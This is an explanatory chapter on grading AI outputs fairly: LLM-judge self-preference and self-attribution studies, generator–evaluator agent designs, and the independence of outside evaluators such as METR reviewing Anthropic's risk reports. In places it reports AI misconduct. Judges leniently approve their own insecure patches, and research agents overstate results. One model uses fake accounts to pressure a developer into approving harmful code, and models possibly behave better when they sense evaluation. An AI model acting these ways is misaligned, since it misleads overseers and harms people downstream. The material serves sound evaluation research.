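Inventors may also put more effort into their own method. They know which settings suit it, and Buchka and colleagues suggest that they will look for a bug when it does badly but accept a rival method's bad result. AI developers face the same temptation. The grading faults that had lowered the CORE-Bench score described earlier needed fixing, but a builder has less reason to check a high score for wrong answers that the grading code accepted, or to investigate a competitor's low score. A team comparing its system with a competitor's could decide in advance to recheck the same number of passes and failures from each.

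## When a model grades its own work

The shop could ask the language model behind its assistant to grade the assistant's answers. It already pays for that model, and the grading would be quick. But the model would be judging its own work, as coding agents do when they review their own changes before a person sees them.

Two biases can make such a judge lenient. Self-preference is a tendency to favour text that resembles the judge's own, even when nothing indicates who wrote it. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to grade an output more leniently when the context presents it as the judge's own. If the shop asks "Was that reply correct?" at the end of the customer's chat, both biases can affect the verdict, but if the shop pastes the reply into a new conversation and asks the model to grade it there, only self-preference can.

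### Are the model's own answers simply better?

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that models that were better at this also favoured their own text more. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported that judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, and suggested that this familiarity caused the bias. But a strong model may also favour its own answers because they are better.

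Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this explanation on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Each of 11 judge models compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in about 97% of the cases where it voted for itself. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still voted for itself 86% of the time.

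Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose it gets 1,250 problems right and 50 wrong. If it votes for itself on 1,210 of the problems it got right and 43 of those it got wrong, 97% of its votes for itself are correct. But it has missed 43 of its 50 mistakes, and the shop needs a grader to find mistakes.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) extends the idea to tasks without an answer key, measuring self-preference by subtracting a reference verdict from the score a judge gives its own answer. Neither method shows whether the judge would overrate a bad answer from another source just as much. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it.

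In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) isolated self-preference by changing which model wrote the answer. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

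On a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, a self-preference of 19 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the same subtraction reduced an initial 36% to almost nothing. Across 37,448 comparisons, it removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference. When the researchers repeated the 2024 test on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models', although GPT-5 rather than a person had decided which summaries were inferior.

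Two unsuccessful answers may not be equally bad, which could distort the comparison. But the results were similar when the researchers matched only answers that made the same mistake. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the swap, so the average of 10% may understate the problem for an organization that uses a large model as its judge.

### Comparing verdicts on the same answer

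*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it, so that a judge would not appear biased just for ranking its own good answer highly.

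All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 1.26. Four of the judges show why a simple count of wins would mislead:

| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Places higher than other judges ranked its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
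| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 looks the most biased when measured by wins, but the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average. It could hardly have moved them up by more than one place, so its rise of 0.97 places doesn't show that it is less biased than the GPT models.

Random mistakes, rather than bias, may explain the figure for Qwen 3.8 27B. The other judges ranked its answers about seventh out of eight, and a judge that makes random mistakes will tend to rank answers like these too high, because they have little room to fall. Random mistakes can't explain why Opus and Terra moved up their own answers, which other judges already ranked in the top half.

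Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so the study shows that model judges disagree with the others about their own answers, but not who is right. GPT-5.6 Sol could have noticed merits in its answers that the other seven models missed, but it is unlikely that all eight have special insight into their own work.

A rubric didn't solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues removed theirs, the average bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used requirements that code can check, such as "no commas". They measured how often a judge marked a failed requirement as met, and divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A judge that wrongly passed 15% of failed requirements in its own outputs and 10% in unrelated models'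 outputs would have a ratio of 1.5.

On simple writing instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. Programming tests produced larger ratios, including 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, and a ratio between two small error rates can be very large. Its own failures might also have been harder to spot. When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, its ratio fell to between 7 and 15, still far above 1.

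Such errors can change a system's overall score. On medical conversations with partly subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored itself over 4 points out of 100 higher than a majority vote of five judges from different developers did, after adjustment for its general leniency. If the shop were choosing between two models with similar scores, a 4-point bonus could determine which one it bought.

Much of a model's preference for its own work probably comes from the writing itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from 200 ready-made sentences, then graded one another's choices. The choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing, even though the selections contained none of the models' own prose.

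Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The preference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. With those two included, a preference of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale remained. Choosing story ingredients is very different from answering customers, but the result suggests that hiding a model's name won't help much if its style is still visible.

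### Judges from the same family

Self-preference may persist if the shop has a supplier's large model grade the answers of the same supplier's small model. Models from one supplier often share training data and style, so the judge may still give higher scores to text like its own.

Ansari and colleagues tested two models from each of four families. Judges ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes judges ranking their own answers, but we can estimate how much the other family member, or sibling, contributed. Let *E* be the number of places by which a model favours its own answer, compared with unrelated judges, and *S* the number by which its sibling favours that answer. If every judge counts equally, the family average gives

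(*E* + *S*) / 2 = 1.27

The earlier figure of 1.22 compared a model with seven other judges, one of them its sibling, which gives

*E* − *S* / 7 = 1.22

Solving these gives an *E* of about 1.4 and an *S* of about 1.2. On this estimate, replacing a model with its sibling would remove only a small part of the bias. These figures also don't rule out that siblings share a sound view of what makes an answer good.

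Pombal and colleagues found a less regular pattern in the medical conversations. The smallest Gemma model overrated its two larger relatives by about 8 and 6 points. GPT-5 overrated itself but underrated its relative GPT-oss-120B by 1.5 points. A shared brand is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues also cite research in which judges favoured models trained on text the judges had generated.

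### Grading an answer the model has just given

Testing for self-attribution bias requires a different experiment, because the judge has to see the same output presented in different ways. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems. The models then rated each patch's correctness, and the researchers ran the software's tests to see whether the patch worked.

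In the baseline condition, the user supplied the patch in a new conversation. In another, the patch appeared as the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers also had models write a patch and rate it in a single response.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. The score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. The judge therefore misranked about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and 11 in 100 when it rated the patch in the same response.

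The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones. This makes the increase harder to correct for than a uniform one, which the shop could have offset by requiring a higher score.

The researchers also tested whether models would approve pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's shared code. They planted comments in the code that encouraged models to write insecure patches, and kept only the cases in which the models did so. They then asked models whether each patch should go ahead. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the context presented the patch as the model's own.

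The model could usually recognise the same bad patch when a user supplied it in a new conversation, so a blind spot shared by the writing and the grading can't explain these results. The original context weakened the model's ability to judge the patch.

The conversation format doesn't fully explain the bias either. A developer can insert text that a model didn't write into its side of a conversation. When Khullar and colleagues did this with another model's patches, the bias was often much weaker or absent. In one comparison, GPT-5's score fell to 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches, but Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when GPT-5's patches were presented as Claude's own previous work. That comparison used two different judges, but tests on many pairs of models also found the largest bias when a model rated its own patch.

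Khullar and colleagues infer that the model in some way recognises what it has just produced, and that producing an answer acts as a commitment to it. They have not identified the mechanism. The effect can mislead developers, who often test a judge on stored outputs, many of them from other models or from people. These outputs lack the cue that makes the judge lenient, so a judge could score 0.99 in that test and then do worse when it reviews its own fresh work. The shop should test its judge on new outputs from the model it will grade, presented exactly as they will be in use.

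Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect in the code experiments. Average ratings of insecure patches typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the judge, another model or nobody as the author. Chae and colleagues found a clearer effect when they labelled story selections as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Judges scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as their own, regardless of who had made it.

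These findings conflict less than they seem to. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test on research proposals, the label lowered feasibility scores and raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, which would fit within the spread that Khullar and colleagues saw. Labels may also matter more for questions of taste than for obvious security flaws. The shop has no reason to include labels, since leaving them out has no downside.

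Having a model reason more before its verdict does not reliably reduce either bias. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent benefits after their swap, and in some cases the bias grew. Khullar and colleagues found no consistent reduction in self-attribution bias when they let a model reason more about insecure code.

Moving the output to a new conversation is a better remedy for self-attribution bias. This takes a little more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again. It does not address self-preference, which all eight of the medical judges showed in new conversations.

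### A generator and an evaluator

Developers of coding agents can build this separation into the system. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the software, and an evaluator tests it.

In the original version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before starting each feature, it proposed what it would build and how to verify success, then negotiated with the evaluator until they agreed. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 test criteria. When the generator finished, the evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and checked the database behind it. It then graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each of these four had a minimum score, and if the work missed any of them, the generator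 received detailed criticism and tried again.

For web page design, the engineer used four other criteria:

- **Design quality:** whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole.
- **Originality:** whether the page shows deliberate choices rather than templates and stock patterns.
- **Craft:** whether spacing, contrast and other technical basics are sound.
- **Functionality:** whether users can understand the page and complete their tasks.

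The engineer gave more weight to design quality and originality because the model already did well on the other two criteria. The prompt included examples with detailed scores to bring the evaluator's judgments closer to the engineer's.

The engineer says the evaluator, though separate from the generator, was still inclined to be generous towards text and code from language models. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions, and did this several times before the grading seemed reasonable. Some bugs still got through, but making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

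The evidence for this is one engineer's experience. In the video game example, a single agent produced a program in which the game did not respond to the controls, while the full system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. The full system also had a planner and a much longer specification, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the evaluator. The person who compared the results had also built the system.

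How useful the evaluator was also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build because the generator could do more without help. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone.

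A team that copies this arrangement should not report the evaluator's final score as an independent result. The web page generator revised its work 5 to 15 times in response to the evaluator's criticism, so it could have adapted to what that evaluator rewards. A grader that was not used in the revisions would give a fairer score.

### Outsiders who graded agents' research

Research is a harder test of self-assessment than a refund reply, because an agent must decide what its experiments have shown. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes agents that had to invent a method for training AI models. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human method that the models had never seen. The best attempt reached 15% of that improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated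 their results, but Epoch AI could check them against the measured performance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that could not be checked against a single number. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and a budget of thousands of dollars. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' reports as they would a conference submission, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

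The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including another agent and outside review software. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, so lenient self-grading does not explain the agents' failure. The agents responded by adding caveats to their reports and continuing with the same weak approach. A strict evaluator can't improve work if the generator can't act on its criticism or doesn't abandon a bad plan.

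The human grading had weaknesses too. The original authors knew that an AI had written the reports, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two of the researchers acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. They recruited collaborators with other views, and the team got similar results when it repeated one of the two tests with a different model and software. But two papers are too few to show how often agents' research would fail.

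## Choosing a separate grader, from a colleague to an outside body

A grader who is separate from the builder can still have reasons to give a wrong verdict, as the experts who rejected the agents' papers show.

A builder can misjudge a reply because they know what was intended, expect it to succeed or have a stake in the result. Another grader may avoid one of these problems but still have another. Graders further removed from the builder tend to have fewer of them, but they also know less about the product and have more difficulty getting access to the organization's records.

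### Degrees of separation

The shop has roughly five kinds of grader to choose from. The entries in this table are inferences from each grader's position, not measurements.

| Grader | Knows the intention? | Expects success? | Gains from a pass? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the project | Not if they missed the planning | Possibly | Through the company's results | A few hours and a briefing on the policy |
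| Domain expert | Knows the policy but perhaps not the instructions | Possibly | If they asked for the assistant | Scarce working time |
| Another team | No | Less likely | Little, if it has a different manager | Time to learn the product |
| Paid outside firm | No | Less likely | Through repeat business | Fees, contracts and limits on customer data |
| Evaluator with no commercial tie | No | Depends on its own views | No fee, but it may want future access | Less control over timing and publication |

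A colleague from the warehouse is the cheapest choice. They have never read the assistant's instructions, and they can look up an order without a new contract. But they work for the same company as the builder and may not want to embarrass someone they know. Keeping the grader's name from the builder would help a little.

A domain expert, such as the head of customer service, knows which replies confuse customers and can give a better-informed verdict. But the expert can also mentally fill gaps in a reply, because they know about unopened goods as well as the builder does. An expert isn't necessarily separate from the project either. If the head of customer service asked for the assistant, a low pass rate reflects on them too.

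Another team has its own product to worry about, so the builder's launch date matters less to it. This works less well if the two teams grade each other's work, because each then has a reason to grade leniently.

An outside firm took no part in the planning and gets no share of the shop's bonus, but it would like to be hired again. A flat fee removes its incentive to pass a particular answer, but not its incentive to please whoever renews the contract. The firm also has to see customer messages, and if the shop removes names, dates and order details to protect privacy, it may remove facts the firm needs for grading.

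An evaluator with no commercial tie might be a university group, a nonprofit or a government institute. Few would evaluate a refund assistant, but developers of the most advanced models do work with them. Even without a fee, the developer may control what the evaluator sees and publishes. Under an unpaid agreement, the nonprofit METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. For the testing part of the assessment, it had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

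Changing the grader helps least with bias from expectations, because an outsider who dislikes chatbots may expect bad answers. Hiding which system wrote an answer works better, and the shop can do that with any of the five graders.

### Handing over the outputs

The hand-over needs an organiser, who can be anyone except the builder and the grader. It could go like this:

1. The builder writes down what the assistant is for and what counts as a pass, and can't change either after seeing the outputs to be graded.
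2. The organiser chooses the test questions and runs both the old and the new version of the assistant on them.
3. The organiser removes system names and version numbers, gives each reply a random code, and shuffles old and new together.
4. The grader receives the customer's message, the reply as the customer would see it, and any source needed to check the facts.
5. The grader passes or fails each reply and writes a short reason that refers to the rubric.
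6. The organiser reveals which version wrote which reply once all the verdicts are in.
7. The builder may contest a grade, but only in writing and only by arguing that the grader misapplied the rubric.

Writing the rubric first is difficult because people often discover what they want by reading outputs. The builder can therefore read a practice batch, revise the rubric as often as necessary, and then leave it unchanged for the real test. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain, who has helped more than 30 companies set up their evaluations, suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. If the rubric could still change during the real test, a builder who saw 40 replies without a return label might decide that customers don't need one.

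The grader should get the information needed to check facts, but nothing that reveals what the builder meant. Husain often had to supply details about the customer, the state of the system at the time (such as stock levels) and a way to look things up, all on one screen. For a refund reply, the grader should see the order date, the product and the published refund policy, but not the assistant's instructions, the builder's notes or the last pass rate. The grader can read the reply before the policy, as suggested earlier, to judge how a customer would understand it.

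A shop launching its first assistant has no old version to mix in, but it could use replies its staff wrote to the same questions. Comparing the grades would also show whether the assistant does better or worse than the staff.

Removing the version number may not hide the version. If every new reply opens with the customer's first name, the grader will soon notice. The organiser can test for this by asking the grader, after the last verdict, to guess which version wrote each reply. With 100 replies from each version, a grader who is only guessing will be right between 86 and 114 times in about 95% of tests. A higher count suggests that something in the replies revealed the version. It could also mean that the new replies were plainly better and the grader assumed the better ones were new, so the organiser should ask what the guesses were based on.

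Appeals can also distort a score, even when every appeal is justified. Suppose the grader passes 160 of 200 answers, but ten of the passes are bad answers and ten of the 40 failures are good ones. The mistakes cancel out, so the pass rate of 80% is correct. The builder then reviews the failures, appeals the ten good answers and wins every appeal. Nobody appeals the ten bad answers that passed, so the pass rate rises to 85%.

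To avoid this, the shop could keep the original pass rate as its result and list the successful appeals separately. If an appeal shows that the rubric was unclear, the grader should clarify it and regrade every answer the change affects, including those that passed.

The builder still has a role, because they can state the assistant's purpose better than anyone else and are often the best person to explain a failure. When the grader sees only that a reply left out the condition about unopened goods, the builder can look at the instructions and find that they never mentioned it.

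A developer and an outside evaluator can agree on a model's grades and still draw different conclusions about safety, so someone should test their explanations too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving harmful code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If the newer models had noticed the test, their good behaviour in it would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

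### The case for one expert close to the product

Husain advises having one expert set the grading standard rather than spreading the grading among many people, because colleagues will disagree about what is acceptable. Most organisations, he argues, have one or two people whose judgment the product's success depends on, such as a psychologist for a mental health assistant or a customer service director for a support chatbot. The expert also has unwritten expectations, which emerge when they have to pass or fail each reply and explain why.

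This is less opposed to separate grading than it sounds, because the expert in this scheme usually isn't the builder. Many developers act as the expert themselves or choose a convenient substitute, such as their boss, which Husain calls "a recipe for disaster".

Husain counts it as an advantage that experts who help shape a product feel invested in it and are more likely to approve of it. That may help the company adopt the assistant, but a grader who is inclined to approve for that reason has acquired part of the builder's bias. In a small company, Husain would accept the chief executive or founder as the expert, though that person may have the largest stake of anyone. When companies do rely on their leaders, he tells them to check the leaders' assumptions regularly against user feedback.

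One expert's verdicts may also be consistent but wrong. If the customer service director misremembers the refund window as 28 days, they will fail every reply that correctly says 30, and their verdicts alone won't reveal the mistake. A second expert who graded 50 of the same answers would probably expose it.

The shop can keep most of what Husain wants by having the director settle the rubric and rule on hard cases in the practice batch, while someone who has not worked on the assistant grades the final test. Husain asks experts to write critiques that a new employee could understand, and the person grading the final test needs about the same kind of explanation.

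A broader objection is that outsiders don't know the product well enough to grade it. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. Suppose a shop accepts Christmas returns until the end of January, but its website still gives 30 days. If the shop's assistant tells a customer that they have six weeks, an outside grader with only the published policy would wrongly fail the reply.

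The outsider lacked a fact, which the shop can supply without revealing what the builder intended the reply to mean. The shop can add the Christmas rule to the grader's sources and have the grader recheck every reply that mentions a deadline. Graders should also be able to question the builder through the organiser, who can pass on facts about products and policies but no opinions about particular replies. The mistaken grade was still useful, since customers can't find the Christmas rule either.

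The objection is stronger when the relevant knowledge is too extensive to summarise on a page. An engineer who has watched a model for months may know better than an outsider with ten days which odd behaviours are harmless. But outsiders sometimes know more than the developer about a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independence of method and supplement the company's expertise. When an outsider needs to know more, the developer can open its records and let its staff talk to the outsider, though this raises the question of how an outsider with that much access stays independent.

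### Conditions for an outside evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Leaders of other AI companies also called for such "embedded" evaluators. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about what would make the arrangement credible. The Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. The letter now has more than 200 signatories, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

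Several of its conditions concern the evaluator's stake in the findings. The AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. The evaluator also needs full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unwelcome result.

Other recommendations concern what the evaluator can see and publish. It should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and it should be able to speak to staff one to one. The company may redact findings only for a limited set of reasons, such as security or intellectual property, and only through a process with a time limit. The company should also embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements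 with one another or with its employees.

These conditions conflict. An evaluator who works in the developer's offices and talks to its engineers every day will understand the system better, but will also learn what it was meant to do and may come to like the engineers. Embedding evaluators from several organisations helps if they reach their verdicts separately.

The Forum had already published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its clauses. The developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose relevant conflicts of interest. A checklist includes the question of whether anyone carrying out the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or one of its direct rivals. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to publish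 and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, thinks these rules miss many of the conflicts they should catch. The word "simultaneously" does not cover someone who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or hopes to join it next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman points to METR's recent assessment of Anthropic. METR's own disclosures, which he cites, show that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".

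He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would embed Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could carry on with the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, under which a panel member with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

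Other ties are harder to put on a checklist. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and a donor to the evaluator may own shares in the company being evaluated. In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman argued that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind many evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long funded work on AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that others have attacked evaluators for their ties to the movement.

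Bak-Coleman reports that people involved in the Forum replied to his first post by pointing to AEF-1, and this led to his second post. AEF-1 addresses part of the first post, since it requires evaluators to disclose many direct ties. It doesn't address the complaint that money can reach an evaluator indirectly, from people whose wealth depends on the companies it evaluates.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the organisation received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations. Transluce took no money from the companies and carried out no paid evaluations, and it refuses funding that would give a funder editorial control. Publishing these figures lets readers weigh them, which is more than most builders offer. But disclosure doesn't remove the donors' possible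 interest in how Transluce graded their employers, and these donors provided more than a third of its income.

Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these ties changed a verdict, and says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable person outside METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of a conflict. The medical trials described earlier give some reason for concern, because unblinded assessors exaggerated more in trials with industry funding, although the funding may not have been the cause.

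Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would be worth a great deal at market prices. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't send its supervisor away.

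The last point is the most serious for anyone who wants METR to restrain Anthropic. METR's published reviews provide some evidence on a different question, whether it can grade Anthropic's claims fairly.

### How METR regraded Anthropic's conclusions

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Its February 2026 report concluded that the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May, METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by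 evidence that appeared later, including the results of its own tests.

A pass rate can't show a verdict like that. If the shop's grader could only have accepted or rejected the claim "our assistant is good enough", the builder would have recorded a pass and learned nothing about the faulty survey. An outsider who regrades a conclusion should therefore grade the reasoning separately.

In August, Anthropic published a second report, covering February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions when much depends on it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) regraded that rating in October in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

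The terms of this review gave Anthropic more power than the open letter would allow. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither. METR made small changes to wording and clarity after comments from Anthropic, but did not change its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they differed on why, attributing it mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. A risk that is low only because models can't do much will rise as they improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples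 that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

The reviewers had agreed to do this work before Anthropic widened METR's access. According to a Japanese news report by Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. They also received company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

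With fuller access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on a more specific point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

One disagreement was about wording. The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative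 than "less than two".

The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. A shop that required a pass rate of 80% could make the same omissions by reporting a score of 80.3% only as "above target", without a margin of error. An outside grader who checks only whether such a sentence is true will pass it. METR also asked what a reader would conclude from the public sentence.

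METR's access came with the condition that Anthropic could redact non-public information from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still report its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about material they can't see. Because they can't check the work themselves, it matters more that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic.

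Preparing records for an outsider can also expose mistakes before the outsider grades anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

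METR accepted Anthropic's overall verdict in all three reviews. Anthropic may have judged its risks well, or METR may be too close to the company, and there is no known correct verdict to check against. But METR's specific objections suggest that it was not simply deferring. It found a counting error, rejected some of the reasoning and questioned whether a threshold still held, and it published these criticisms even though Anthropic controls its access. A reviewer with no ties to Anthropic might have been harsher, but would probably have seen less information.

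### Who chooses the evaluator

The developer still chose the evaluator in this case. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complains that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside assessors the companies select. This overlooks government testers such as the UK's institute, but the complaint fits most private arrangements. The Federation proposes an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would depend less on the companies they grade.

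An assessor whom the developer selects and pays has the same interest in being hired again as the shop's paid outside firm. The shop could weaken that interest by having its finance director, rather than the builder's manager, choose the firm and agree to a fixed-term contract that the shop can't end early because of a low pass rate. The firm should send its full report to the finance director and the builder at the same time, so that the builder can answer the findings but can't soften them before the director reads them.

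## How a model grades the first pass

The separate grader, whoever the shop chooses, can't read 2,000 answers every time the assistant changes, but a model judge can. In RAND's tests, GPT-4.1 graded 47 student essays in about 10 seconds for $0.19. At that rate, 2,000 would take about seven minutes and cost about $8. The judge therefore does the first pass, while the separate grader writes its rubric and checks its verdicts. The judge should not be the model behind the assistant, because models tend to favor their own answers (self-preference).

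### One grading call

A grading call is a request to the judge for one verdict. For a refund reply, the request contains the customer's message, the complete reply, the rubric, and the facts needed to check the reply, such as the order date, the product and the published policy. It may also include a reference answer, a reply that an expert has approved. It ends with instructions for the format of the verdict.

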